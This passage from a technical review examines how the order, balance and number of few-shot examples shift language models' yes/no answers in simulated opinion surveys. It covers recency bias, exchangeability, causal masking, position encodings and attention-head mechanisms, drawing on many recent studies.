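| 1 "yes", 3 "no" | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 "yes", 2 "no" (one set) | 55.5 | 61.5 |
| 2 "yes", 2 "no" (another set) | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| 3 "yes", 1 "no" | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human verdicts | 56.5 | 63.5 |

Prompts with mostly "yes" examples raised the acceptance rate by 20 to 30 points, but prompts with mostly "no" examples did not lower it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tends to accept, so a majority of "no" examples must first overcome this tendency. The toy model could produce the same asymmetry if many rejected answers had a yes-probability just below 0.5 and few accepted answers had one just above it.

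The evidence for the asymmetry is weak, though. Only one set of examples had three "yes" verdicts, and it also had a different mix of question types from the other sets, so some of the jump could come from those particular examples.

### Changing the order compared with changing the examples

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of examples matters far more than their order, as many researchers have assumed. They used fourteen open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and put each set in ten orders.

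The study measured order sensitivity as the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten orders of each set of examples, averaged over the sets. It measured the effect of changing the examples as the standard deviation across the ten sets with the order fixed, averaged over the orders. The averages were 2.0 accuracy points for order and 2.3 for the choice of examples. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order, with 2.3 points against 2.0.

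The choice of examples would probably matter more in an opinion survey than in the classification tasks. Li and colleagues included the same number of examples for every label, so choosing a different set never changed the balance of labels. Sets of answered opinion questions can differ greatly in how many answers are "yes".

The limited size of the test also makes the two figures look more alike. The researchers tested each prompt on 500 questions. If two orders are equally accurate in general, but only one of them is right on a tenth of the questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point across such orders. Changing the examples produces the same kind of chance variation, so chance adds to both figures.

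The 39-point gap that Zhao and colleagues found is a range between extremes, while Li and colleagues' 2 points are an average standard deviation, so comparing them doesn't show that order effects have shrunk. If accuracy followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, 24 permutations would typically have a range of about 8 points. Zhao and colleagues also reported a striking case from a single task, while Li and colleagues averaged over many tasks and models.

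The film-review prompts also had only four examples and two possible answers, while the later classification prompts had 8 to 28 examples and 4 to 14 possible answers. Each example may have less influence when there are more of them, although this depends on the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports little variation across five orderings of many examples on tasks that need no reasoning. When the examples contained worked reasoning, adding more of them increased the variation.

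Order effects may well have shrunk since 2021, but measuring the change would require running the same prompts on old and new models. Neither figure measures how much reordering changes the probability of a yes answer.

### Whether the last items always dominate

Some models largely offset recency bias. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts contained twelve sentences labelled with invented words such as "foo" and "bar", and the models had to label one more. Reordering the sentences did not change the correct label's average lead over the other label. But on half of the prompts, the lead moved by more than 1.0 in log-odds, enough to take a probability from 0.50 to 0.73.

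Gao and Gao also found components inside the models that make them less likely to answer with the most recent label. When they disabled 24 of these components in Qwen3-4B, the model favoured whichever label came last. A model can therefore be biased towards late examples without the last one dominating its answer.

In a different kind of task, early items had more influence than later ones. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave fifteen models long lists of items and asked which of two labels applied to most of them. For example, a model had to say whether most of 2,000 reviews were positive or negative. In the main experiment, 1,100 items had one label and 900 the other. The researchers kept only items that two of the models had classified correctly when shown each one alone, so the difficulty lay in combining them.

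The same items appeared in seven different orders. Models were generally most accurate when all the majority items came first, and more than half were least accurate when those items were in the middle. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst orders. The gap was 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70 for GPT-5.4 nano and 90 for Llama 4 Maverick. The gaps for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 mean little because about nine in ten runs gave no usable answer.

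Picking the best and worst of seven arrangements makes the gap look larger than it is. Most of the accuracies come from only thirty runs each. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, chance could produce a gap of about 20 points if the runs were independent. Chance does not explain the larger gaps or the repeated advantage of putting the majority first.

This advantage probably arose because models did not go through the whole list. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 72 percent of them, the model mainly discussed items in order from the beginning, and it typically stopped within the first 200. When the majority items come last, the first 900 items all carry the minority label, so a model that stops early discusses only minority items.

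The correct answer in this task depended on the whole list, and the items had no labels, so the model had to work out each label and count them. A few-shot prompt, by contrast, already includes the answers, and the model can respond to the last few without counting. The results show that late items are not always the most influential, but they do not rule out recency bias in few-shot prompts.

### The order of questions in a survey

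Researchers sometimes put a whole questionnaire in one prompt to save money, and order matters there too. The model's own earlier answers then act somewhat like examples for the later questions. Because the model generates these answers, unlike the fixed ones in a few-shot prompt, a wrong answer near the beginning can affect every answer after it.

*SCBO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Order Matters*, had models predict how real survey respondents answered groups of related questions. Each prompt included some of the respondent's known answers. It put the easier questions first, defined as those most similar to a question with a known answer, and arranged the known answers to match.

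A random order lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max on the World Values Survey, and grouping the questions at random lowered it more. The shuffling changed the order of both the known answers and the new questions, so the result does not show which change mattered.

Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, measured the share of "yes" answers directly. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash play 1,141 fictional Koreans, each answering 36 questions in a single prompt. The model completed the questionnaire three times in a fixed order and once in a random order that differed for each person. The table shows the percentage who said they had used each service. Of the three fixed-order runs, it includes only the first two.

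| Service | Fixed order | Fixed order, repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 33.4 | 31.9 | 60.1 |
| Paid content subscription | 40.1 | 39.0 | 49.8 |
| Generative AI | 41.1 | 40.5 | 46.9 |
| Social networks | 49.5 | 46.7 | 53.2 |
| Metaverse | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Mobile messenger | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| Video streaming | 64.1 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| YouTube | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

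Repeated runs with the examples in a fixed order differed by at most 2.8 points on any service, so the first four changes in the table are too large to be chance variation. The random-order figures are averages over more than a thousand orders, so a particular order could give a more extreme result.

Recency bias does not explain the largest change. In the fixed order, the question about short-form video came right after those about streaming and YouTube. Kim and Cho counted the short-form answers only for people who said they used streaming services, and all of these people also said "yes" to YouTube. Recency bias would have raised the short-form figure in the fixed order, but the figure was 26.7 points lower than in the random order. The topics of the earlier questions probably mattered more than the word "yes" in the answers.

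Human respondents show similar effects. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Fifty percent of respondents said Clinton was honest when his question came first, and 57 percent did when it came after Gore's. For Gore, the figure was 68 percent when his question came first and 60 percent when it came second.

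A single model's yes-probability can behave differently from the percentage of people who say yes. Kang asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct 18 pairs of yes/no questions in both orders, keeping the first answer in the conversation. For 17 of the pairs, the model gave nearly all the probability to one answer. When a model answers this way, swapping two questions tends to either leave its yes-probability almost unchanged or flip it from near 0 to near 1. If it says "yes" in nine orders out of ten, its yes-probability has a range of nearly 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.3.

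## What adding or removing examples does

When Haller and colleagues removed examples from their Swiss prompts, the bias scores seemed to change more than when they reordered the examples, but the cause was unclear. Removing examples can change the answer format the model has seen, the balance of "yes" and "no" answers, the information about whose opinions the model is continuing, and the last answer before the target question.

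### Four changes behind one number

The effect of format is easiest to see in a prompt that loses its only example:

> Should the government widen busy motorways? no
>
> Should the country build new nuclear power plants?

Without the motorway line, nothing in the prompt indicates that a one-word answer should come next. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect of leaving out examples on three base models that had to match short descriptions to one of four animals. With no examples, the models gave the correct word a probability of at most 0.002. With eight examples and balanced labels, they gave it 0.33 to 0.82. But the examples did not make the two smallest models better at choosing among the four words. Pythia 1B's accuracy fell from 80 to 78 percent and Llama 3.2 1B's from 95 to 78.

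Now take a list with three answers:

> Should the state legalise cannabis? yes
>
> Should the government widen busy motorways? no
>
> Should the voting age fall to 16? yes
>
> Should the country build new nuclear power plants?

Removing the motorway question doesn't change the format or the last answer, but every remaining answer is now "yes". Liu tested this kind of imbalance with eight examples, each labelled "dog" or "cat". When all eight were labelled "cat", six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters recognised at most 12 percent of the dog descriptions, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B recognised 42 percent with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but none with eight "cat" labels.

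Liu attributes this to the models treating the words in the answer position as the complete list of permitted answers. When the labels were five nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42 to 67 percent of the probability on those words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". If yes/no questions work the same way, a model shown only "yes" answers would treat "no" as not permitted, not just as less likely. The effect may be weaker in chatbots. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, the gap between balanced and one-sided labels shrank to 18 points when Liu used the chat format.

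Short lists of examples are often one-sided by chance. If a respondent answered "yes" to thirty questions and "no" to thirty, three answers picked at random will all be the same about 24 percent of the time. With fifteen answers, this almost never happens, but the share of "yes" still varies by about 11 percentage points around one half.

Removing the voting-age question instead would make "no" the last answer, but it would also change the balance from two "yes" answers and one "no" to one of each. Liu tested the effect of position separately by moving one "dog" example within a list of seven "cat" examples. The "dog" example had no effect when it came first, but it raised accuracy on dog descriptions from 0 to 100 percent when it came last.

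Two prompts can also agree in format, balance and last answer and still describe different people:

> Should the country raise the minimum wage? yes
>
> Should the army get more money? no
>
> Should the state redistribute income?

> Should the army get more money? yes
>
> Should the country raise the minimum wage? no
>
> Should the state redistribute income?

The first respondent is probably on the left and the second on the right, so a model that answers in line with their opinions should lean towards "yes" in the first prompt and "no" in the second. Removing any example leaves the model with less information about the respondent's politics.

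In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 statements, each with the answer that a certain kind of person would give, such as someone who thinks life has no meaning. As more examples were added, the probability of an answer that fitted the person rose slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelled off. A bias towards one word could not produce this result, because "yes" fitted the person for half the statements in the collection and "no" for the other half.

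They explain the curve with Bayes' rule. The log-odds that the model is continuing this person equal a starting value plus the evidence from the examples, and the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. To see the shape, suppose the probability starts at 0.01, which is −4.6 in log-odds, and the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability |
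|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| 16 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| 64 | +3.4 | 0.97 |

Cutting the list from 64 examples to 16 lowers the probability by 0.62, but cutting it from 16 to 4 lowers the probability by only 0.28, even though both cuts remove three quarters of the examples. The probability of a yes would fall on statements this person agrees with and rise on the others, so an average over both kinds of statement could stay at one half as the list shrinks.

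### From no examples to one

Adding the first example changes all four things at once. It introduces the format, and its answer is both the last one in the list and the only one, so the list is entirely yes or entirely no. It also makes a single opinion represent all of the person's views.

Adding a single example to a prompt could make GPT-3 less accurate. Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that the model often repeated that example's label. On a task with fourteen topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0 percent with no examples to 25.9 percent with one.

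More recent evidence suggests that a single example also makes models less sensitive to small changes in the prompt template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke down open models' log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from words and combinations of words in the question, and measured how much these contributions changed between templates. The measure runs from 0 to 2, and the fifty models they ranked scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Adding examples lowered the score in every model they tested both with and without examples. For most of these models, the first example lowered the score the most, and further examples lowered it by smaller amounts.

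The main tests used multiple-choice exam questions, and the measure tracks what happens inside the model as it answers. Even when changing the template did not change the answer, 60 to 80 percent of the important internal contributions changed substantially. However, models with lower scores on this measure tended to give more consistent answers. Qin and colleagues found the same benefit from examples when they paraphrased instructions for open-ended tasks.

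These two findings are compatible, because steadiness across wordings and a lean towards one answer are different quantities. Suppose one wording of a target question gives log-odds of −0.5 and another gives +0.5. A single example reduces the effect of the wording to 0.2 in either direction, but also pushes the log-odds by 1.5 towards its own answer:

| Example | Wording A | Wording B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
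| None | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| One answered "yes" | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| One answered "no" | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Adding an example shrinks the gap between wordings to a quarter of its size, but the choice of example can move the yes-probability by more than 0.6. A researcher who tried several wordings with one fixed example would see the smaller gap and miss the effect of the example.

Part of the improvement comes from measuring the gap in probabilities. Adding 1.5 to both log-odds would shrink that gap from 0.24 to 0.15, even though the effect of wording on the log-odds would stay the same. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by working in log-odds.

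### From five earlier answers to fifty

The largest experiment on the number of earlier yes/no answers tested judgments rather than opinions. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts, which were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes" or evenly split. Across 84,088 calls, the study reports an average shift of about five percentage points.

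The direction of that shift is confusing. Temkit's score is the change in the share of "no" after a mostly-"no" or an even history, but the change in the share of "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history. Converting all three averages to the share of "yes" gives:

| Earlier verdicts | Published score | Change in share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
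| 90% "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

By this definition, every kind of history made "yes" more common, although the abstract and the main results describe a shift towards "no". Other data in the paper support the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of "yes" for the code items was 0.13 without a history and rose in all four conditions Temkit tested. Llama 3.2 3B's probability started at 0.14 and also rose in all four. In five comments the paper lists, GPT-4.1 Nano went from ten "no" answers out of ten to ten "yes" answers after a mostly-"no" history.

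The five-point figure is the average of the three published scores, so the mostly-"yes" condition partly cancels the other two. If all three shifts are measured towards "yes", the average is about nine points. The shift was smallest after the mostly-"yes" history, the opposite of what majority-label bias would produce. On these averages, having a history mattered more than which verdict was more common in it.

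A follow-up with two models suggests that the kind of example matters too. Temkit replaced fifty code verdicts, evenly split between yes and no, with fifty factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The rise in "yes" answers shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. A longer prompt alone explains less than half of the shift in these models. The verdicts on similar items explain more, perhaps because they indicate what standard to apply.

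Averaged across all twelve models, the score did not grow when the number of earlier verdicts rose from 5 to 50. The experiment did not test lists of one to four verdicts, the range in which Qin and colleagues saw the fastest change, so the effect there remains unknown. At least one model departed from the flat average. When Temkit read the first-token probabilities of Llama 3.2 3B, going from 5 verdicts to 50 raised the yes-probability by a further 0.04 after mostly-"no" histories and 0.13 after mostly-"yes" ones.

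Items on which a model had given mixed answers without a history shifted more. The average score was −0.135 for the most uncertain items and −0.041 for those on which the model had always given the same answer. An equal shift in log-odds on every item would produce this pattern. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the size of the shift regardless of direction, but chance inflates that figure. Each share comes from ten answers, and for an evenly divided item two such shares typically differ by about 0.2 even if nothing has changed. Opinion questions on which a model is undecided could also shift more, but a test about code and meals can't establish by how much.

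Temkit concludes that the position of skewed verdicts does not matter, but its test is weak evidence against recency bias. Each list had fifty verdicts, five of them mostly "no" and the other 45 evenly split. The score was −0.36 with the five at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread throughout. An evenly split list of fifty averaged −0.375 on the same items (−0.30 for one of the two models and −0.45 for the other). The five skewed verdicts had no measurable effect in any position, so the test can't show whether position matters when skewed verdicts do have an effect.

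### Hundreds of examples

The order of the examples matters less when the list is very long. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) gave open models of about 7 billion parameters up to 2,000 labelled sentences. Reordering 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as reordering 10. The choice of examples also mattered less in longer lists. On questions from bank customers, picking the examples most similar to the target instead of random ones raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example and by 4.9 points with 1,500.

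These tasks had between 6 and 151 possible labels. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested models on a task with two labels, detecting illicit promotion. Order mattered most when there were few examples, and its effect shrank quickly as the number rose. The label of the example nearest the target still affected how often models flagged harmless texts as illicit.

The order of examples can matter even in a long list. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 examples by label, accuracy was 25.7 points lower than with a random order. The nearest equivalent in a questionnaire is to put all the "yes" answers before all the "no" answers. A few random permutations of sixty answers will almost never include such an arrangement, so a study that finds random orders harmless has not ruled out harm from a sorted list.

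Adding examples can also keep improving the format of a model's answers after accuracy has stopped improving. On one task, with 50 to 3,000 examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B soon reached their best accuracy but kept producing fewer invalid labels as the number of examples grew. Measuring the probability of "yes" would not detect this change.

More examples do not always help, even when all of them are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), eight worked examples on a hard logic test raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 27B from 82.0 to 87.1 percent but lowered that of Qwen3.5 9B from 73.3 to 71.5 percent. Adding irrelevant facts to the examples, with their answers unchanged, lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 57.8 to 51.9 percent, slightly below the 53.0 percent it scored with no examples. The number, format and balance of the examples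 were the same in both versions, so their text also affects accuracy.

For surveys, long lists of examples are mainly a way to describe a person. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the answers of 1,271 Baltimore residents to 258 questions and had it predict their answers to 22 new ones before the real survey took place. The predicted ranking of the new questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the real ranking. The ranking by how far conservatives and liberals differed correlated at only 0.08, although the rankings from two random halves of the real respondents also correlated at only 0.35. All the prompts contained the full set of answers, so the experiment does not show how accurate the predictions would have been with only 50.

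### How to isolate the number of examples

None of these experiments varies only the number of examples before an opinion question. Bigelow and colleagues come closest, but their examples describe an artificial character. Bertsch and colleagues used a helpful sampling method. They shuffled the full collection ten times and took the first 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of each shuffle, so each longer list contained the shorter ones. But they added the new examples at the end, which also changed the last example.

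A better design for a questionnaire would grow the list at the front. Take a respondent who answered "yes" to 36 of sixty questions and "no" to 24:

1. Choose one question, with its answer, to stand last in every list.
2. Add four random examples before it to make a list of five with three "yes" answers and two "no" answers. Then add more at the front to reach 10, 20, 40 and 60, always with three "yes" answers for every two "no" answers.
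3. Repeat this with at least fifty random draws. If the change from one length to the next has a standard deviation of 0.10 across draws, fifty draws estimate its average with a standard error of about 0.014.
4. Run everything again with the last answer reversed, and reverse one opposite answer among the other four in the shortest list to keep the balance.
5. Use exactly the same instruction and the same target line at zero examples, which the Swiss study did not do.

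The random draws matter because a longer list also has a different beginning. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tests with 32 film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B had 83.4 percent accuracy with the first 24 examples altered and 97.1 percent with the last 24 altered. Fixing the last example does not remove this kind of effect, but averaging over many draws prevents the result from depending on any one opening.

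One of the four changes remains, because every real answer adds information about the respondent. To isolate its effect, the researcher can run a second set of prompts that shuffles the respondent's answers among the questions, leaving only the last answer in place. This keeps the number of examples, their format and the balance of yes and no answers the same, but the answers no longer describe a coherent person. If the yes-probability changes with prompt length in both sets, the cause is the number of examples or the length of the prompt. If it changes only with the real answers, the cause is the added information about the respondent.

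To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length, a third set of prompts could replace the missing examples with factual questions of similar length, as Temkit did. The answers to these questions should not be "yes" or "no", since that would reintroduce the yes/no format and the balance between the two answers.

Seven target questions, five lengths, fifty draws, two last answers, and both real and shuffled answers make 7,000 prompts per respondent, plus seven with no examples. The results should include the log-odds and the total probability of "yes" and "no" at every length. If a base model gives neither word a usable probability without examples, the comparison has to start at five examples.

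## Why order matters inside the model

The order of the examples in a prompt changes a language model's probability of answering yes, partly because of how the model processes text and partly because of what it learned in training. A model that used the examples only as information about the person who answered them would give the same probability in every order.

### Evidence that adds up

Suppose a respondent is either on the left or on the right, and a model has to infer which from three answers. Suppose also that, within each group, one answer reveals nothing about another. Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, then gives these two lines, where the vertical bar means "given":

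P(left | answers) = P(left) × P(answer 1 | left) × P(answer 2 | left) × P(answer 3 | left) / P(answers)

P(right | answers) = P(right) × P(answer 1 | right) × P(answer 2 | right) × P(answer 3 | right) / P(answers)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(answers), and taking the logarithm turns the products into a sum:

log-odds of left = ln [P(left) / P(right)] + the sum, over the three answers, of ln [P(answer | left) / P(answer | right)]

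Each answer contributes one term, and a sum is the same in any order. With invented percentages, the terms could be:

| Answer | Given by the left | Given by the right | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage: "yes" | 80% | 20% | +1.39 |
| More money for the army: "no" | 60% | 30% | +0.69 |
| Widen busy motorways: "yes" | 30% | 60% | −0.69 |

If both sides were equally likely at the start, the log-odds that the respondent is on the left are 1.39, which is a probability of 0.80. If 90 percent of the left and 20 percent of the right favour redistributing income, the probability of a yes on that question should be 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76 in all six orders. In the toy model of recency bias, by contrast, an answer's contribution depends on its position.

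Real answers are not independent within a political camp. Two questions about the minimum wage overlap, so adding both contributions in full would count some of the evidence twice. Order can still be irrelevant, but only if the answers are exchangeable, meaning that a sequence of them has the same probability in every order. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti connects exchangeability to Bayes' rule. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains that if a sequence that could continue indefinitely is exchangeable, its items behave as if they were independent given some hidden fact, which can be much more detailed than "left" or "right".

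### When order carries information

Exchangeability is an assumption about how the answers were produced, and it fails for many conversations. If someone supports nuclear power, hears about its costs and then opposes it, the last answer is their current view. Swapping the two answers would describe someone who moved from opposition to support. Question order also affected people's answers in the Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore.

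A model should therefore ignore order in some tasks and use it in others. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models on choices people made in psychology experiments, then shuffled the trials in two of the experiments. The models' predictions hardly depended on order when the trials were independent, but did depend on it when a participant's earlier responses had determined what came next.

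The examples in the Swiss prompts count as independent trials, because a politician's published answers describe the same politician in any order. But a chat prompt presents them as turns in a conversation, where recent turns often matter more. The model may therefore give late examples extra weight partly because doing so is useful in ordinary conversations, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation with opinion questions.

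### Whether models update like this

Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of exchangeability. If a drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50, the generated results contain no new information, so on average they should not change the model's prediction for the next patient. They gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models sequences of random zeros and ones and had them continue the sequences. After 50 observed values, most models passed the test when they generated 25 more, but they failed more often when they generated 100. GPT-4 also failed some of the shorter tests.

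These failures rule out exact Bayesian updating in those models, but they do not measure how far an answer moves when the examples are reordered. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that the departures from Bayesian updating make predictions only slightly worse. They scored predictions by log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks. After 256 random zeros and ones, the log loss of Qwen2.5 7B was only 0.02 bits higher than that of the Bayesian predictions.

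A model can predict almost as well as Bayes' rule and still change its answer to a survey question from a mild "yes" to a mild "no" when the order of the examples changes. Suppose the ideal yes-probability is 0.50, but one order gives 0.58 and another gives 0.42. Each of these answers increases the expected log loss by only about 0.02 bits.

Newer models can follow Bayes' rule closely if they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had five models identify invented proteins from simulated measurements and gave them all the probabilities they needed. None of the models was accurate without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B performed as well as a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable base models update more consistently, which is some evidence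 of progress even without reasoning. But a yes-probability taken from the first token is measured before the model can reason, and Filbry and colleagues found models least reliable without reasoning.

The departures sometimes favour earlier evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports an experiment that placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten items, with neutral text in the other places. Four of the tested model versions changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first.

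### Causal masking

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its representation, and updates that list in every layer. The updates use attention, which combines information from other tokens and gives some more weight than others. In causal models, which include GPT, Llama and Qwen, a mask sets the weight of all later tokens to zero. These models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy it from the input.

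Take two examples from the earlier prompt:

> Should the state legalise cannabis? yes
>
> Should the government widen busy motorways? no

In this order, the representation of "no" can include information about the cannabis answer, but the representation of "yes" cannot include anything about motorways. Swapping the examples reverses this. The target question comes after both examples, so the model can use both when answering it, but their representations differ between the two orders.

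Xiang, Yan and colleagues measured this difference in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024). They moved one example through a list of ten and compared the representations of one of its tokens at different positions, using a similarity score where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. The similarity between two positions fell as low as 0.553 in Llama 2 7B, but was typically above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL, a prefix model in which every token of the prompt can draw on every other token, including later ones.

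The researchers then tested whether prefix models also give steadier answers. They had models rate film reviews on a five-point scale, using prompts with ten examples, and repeated the task with the examples in 20 random orders. They took the reviews that a model rated correctly by majority vote across the orders and counted how many of them it got wrong in at least one order.

| Model | Type | Majority-vote accuracy | Correct by vote, but wrong in some orders |
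|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | Prefix | 36.4% | 6.7% |
| Flan-UL2 | Prefix | 55.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | Causal | 48.3% | 58.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | Causal | 49.4% | 44.9% |

The lowest figure comes from the least accurate model, and a model can be stable because it keeps giving the same few ratings. Flan-UL2 is a better comparison because it was more accurate and far steadier than the causal models. The gap was smaller on exam questions, where the figures were about 10 to 11 percent for prefix models and 18 to 25 percent for causal ones. The two groups also differ in their training, so the comparison can't establish that the mask is the cause.

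Experiments that change the attention inside a single model give better evidence. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 causal models on reading questions, each with a passage, a question and four answer options. Accuracy was 69.3 percent with the passage first and 54.5 percent with it last. With the passage last, the models did about as well as with no passage, because the representations of the options could not include any information from it.

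Ok and Lee then put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, and accuracy fell to 42.5 percent. They also put the passage last and replaced the representations of the options with those from the passage-first order, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, because the model could use the passage when processing the second copy.

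The problem should be milder in a few-shot opinion prompt because the target question comes last, so the model can use every example when answering it. The model still processes the early examples without information about the later ones. The mask also doesn't make a large order effect inevitable. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering twenty data points changed very little in the predictions of a causal model trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions.

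### Position encodings

The other source of order sensitivity is the position encoding, which marks each token's position. Without it, attention would ignore the order of the tokens it can use. Llama and Qwen use rotary encodings, which make the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Moving an example closer to the target question can therefore raise or lower its attention weight, even if its representation stays the same.

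Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at the beginning of every example in Qwen2.5 7B, without changing the text, so the encoding no longer showed which example came first. On sequences whose order carried no information, the variance of the predictions across orders fell to about a twentieth of its original value. The predictions became slightly less accurate, probably because the model was never trained with such numbering.

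They ran the same test on a task in which the first example had a special meaning. Restarting the numbering there reduced the typical probability of the correct answer from about 0.88 to 0.52. The model needed its position information for this task, so removing it everywhere would not be a good remedy for order effects.

In another test, small models trained without any position encoding gave the same prediction in every order, and Chlon and colleagues conclude that the encoding is the source of the problem. But these models averaged over their tokens in a way that ignores order, which a causal mask would normally prevent. The test therefore isolates the effect of the encoding and can't show whether masking also matters. In the Qwen test, most of the variation disappeared even with the mask in place. That task used simple symbols, though, and masking may matter more when the examples are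 full questions whose meanings interact.

### Late examples and the brakes

Position encodings make it possible for a model to favour late examples, and training determines whether it does. Gao and Gao's study of sentences with invented labels traces how this happens. The work is done by attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side in each layer. Gao and Gao describe these steps in Qwen3-4B:

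1. About twenty heads in the middle layers add the category of each example sentence, such as "complaint", to the representation of the label that follows it.
2. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare the new sentence's category with the stored ones and copy the labels that match.
3. The 24 heads that offset recency bias, called brakes, lower the score of the most recent label.

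Gao and Gao measure the effects as changes in log-odds, in natural-logarithm units called nats. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and two nats by about 7.4. Disabling twenty readers reduced the correct label's lead by 0.74 nats, while disabling twenty random heads had almost no effect. Disabling the brakes raised the lead by 1.39 nats, so the brakes suppress correct answers as well as recent ones.

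The readers give more attention to later examples. The last example gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an otherwise equal first one, a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats. The brakes cancel this effect on average, but individual prompts still shift, half of them by more than a nat.

These shifts go in both directions, so they cancel when averaged, as they could for the Swiss politicians. Suppose the readers push one prompt towards its last label by 2.2 nats and another by 0.2, and the brakes push each back by 1.2 nats. The remaining shifts are +1.0 and −1.0, which average to zero. If the model would otherwise be evenly split on both prompts, it gives the last label a probability of 0.73 on the first and 0.27 on the second.

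The copying also depends on repetition. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20 percent of the time with one example per label, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. Gao and Gao found an internal signal that turns on once any label has appeared twice and makes the readers attend to the examples. Any three yes/no answers include a repeat, so if opinion prompts work the same way, this signal would turn on by the third example.

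Unlike invented labels, "yes" and "no" already have meanings. When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", only about half of the lead came from the examples. The other half came from the meanings of the words and mostly bypassed these heads. Gao and Gao did not test opinion questions, where the proportions could differ.

### Changing one earlier answer

The Swiss order test changed both the topic and the answer of the last example. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) changed only the answer to the earlier question. Each conversation contained two yes/no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong inserted "yes" or "no" as the answer to the first question and measured the model's answer to the second. The study used 3,600 ordered pairs of questions, covering 120 activities, foods, animals and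 social groups, and tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main prompt told the models to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey.

The coupling of a pair is the change in log-odds that the first answer causes:

coupling = log-odds of "yes" to the second question after a first "yes" − log-odds after a first "no"

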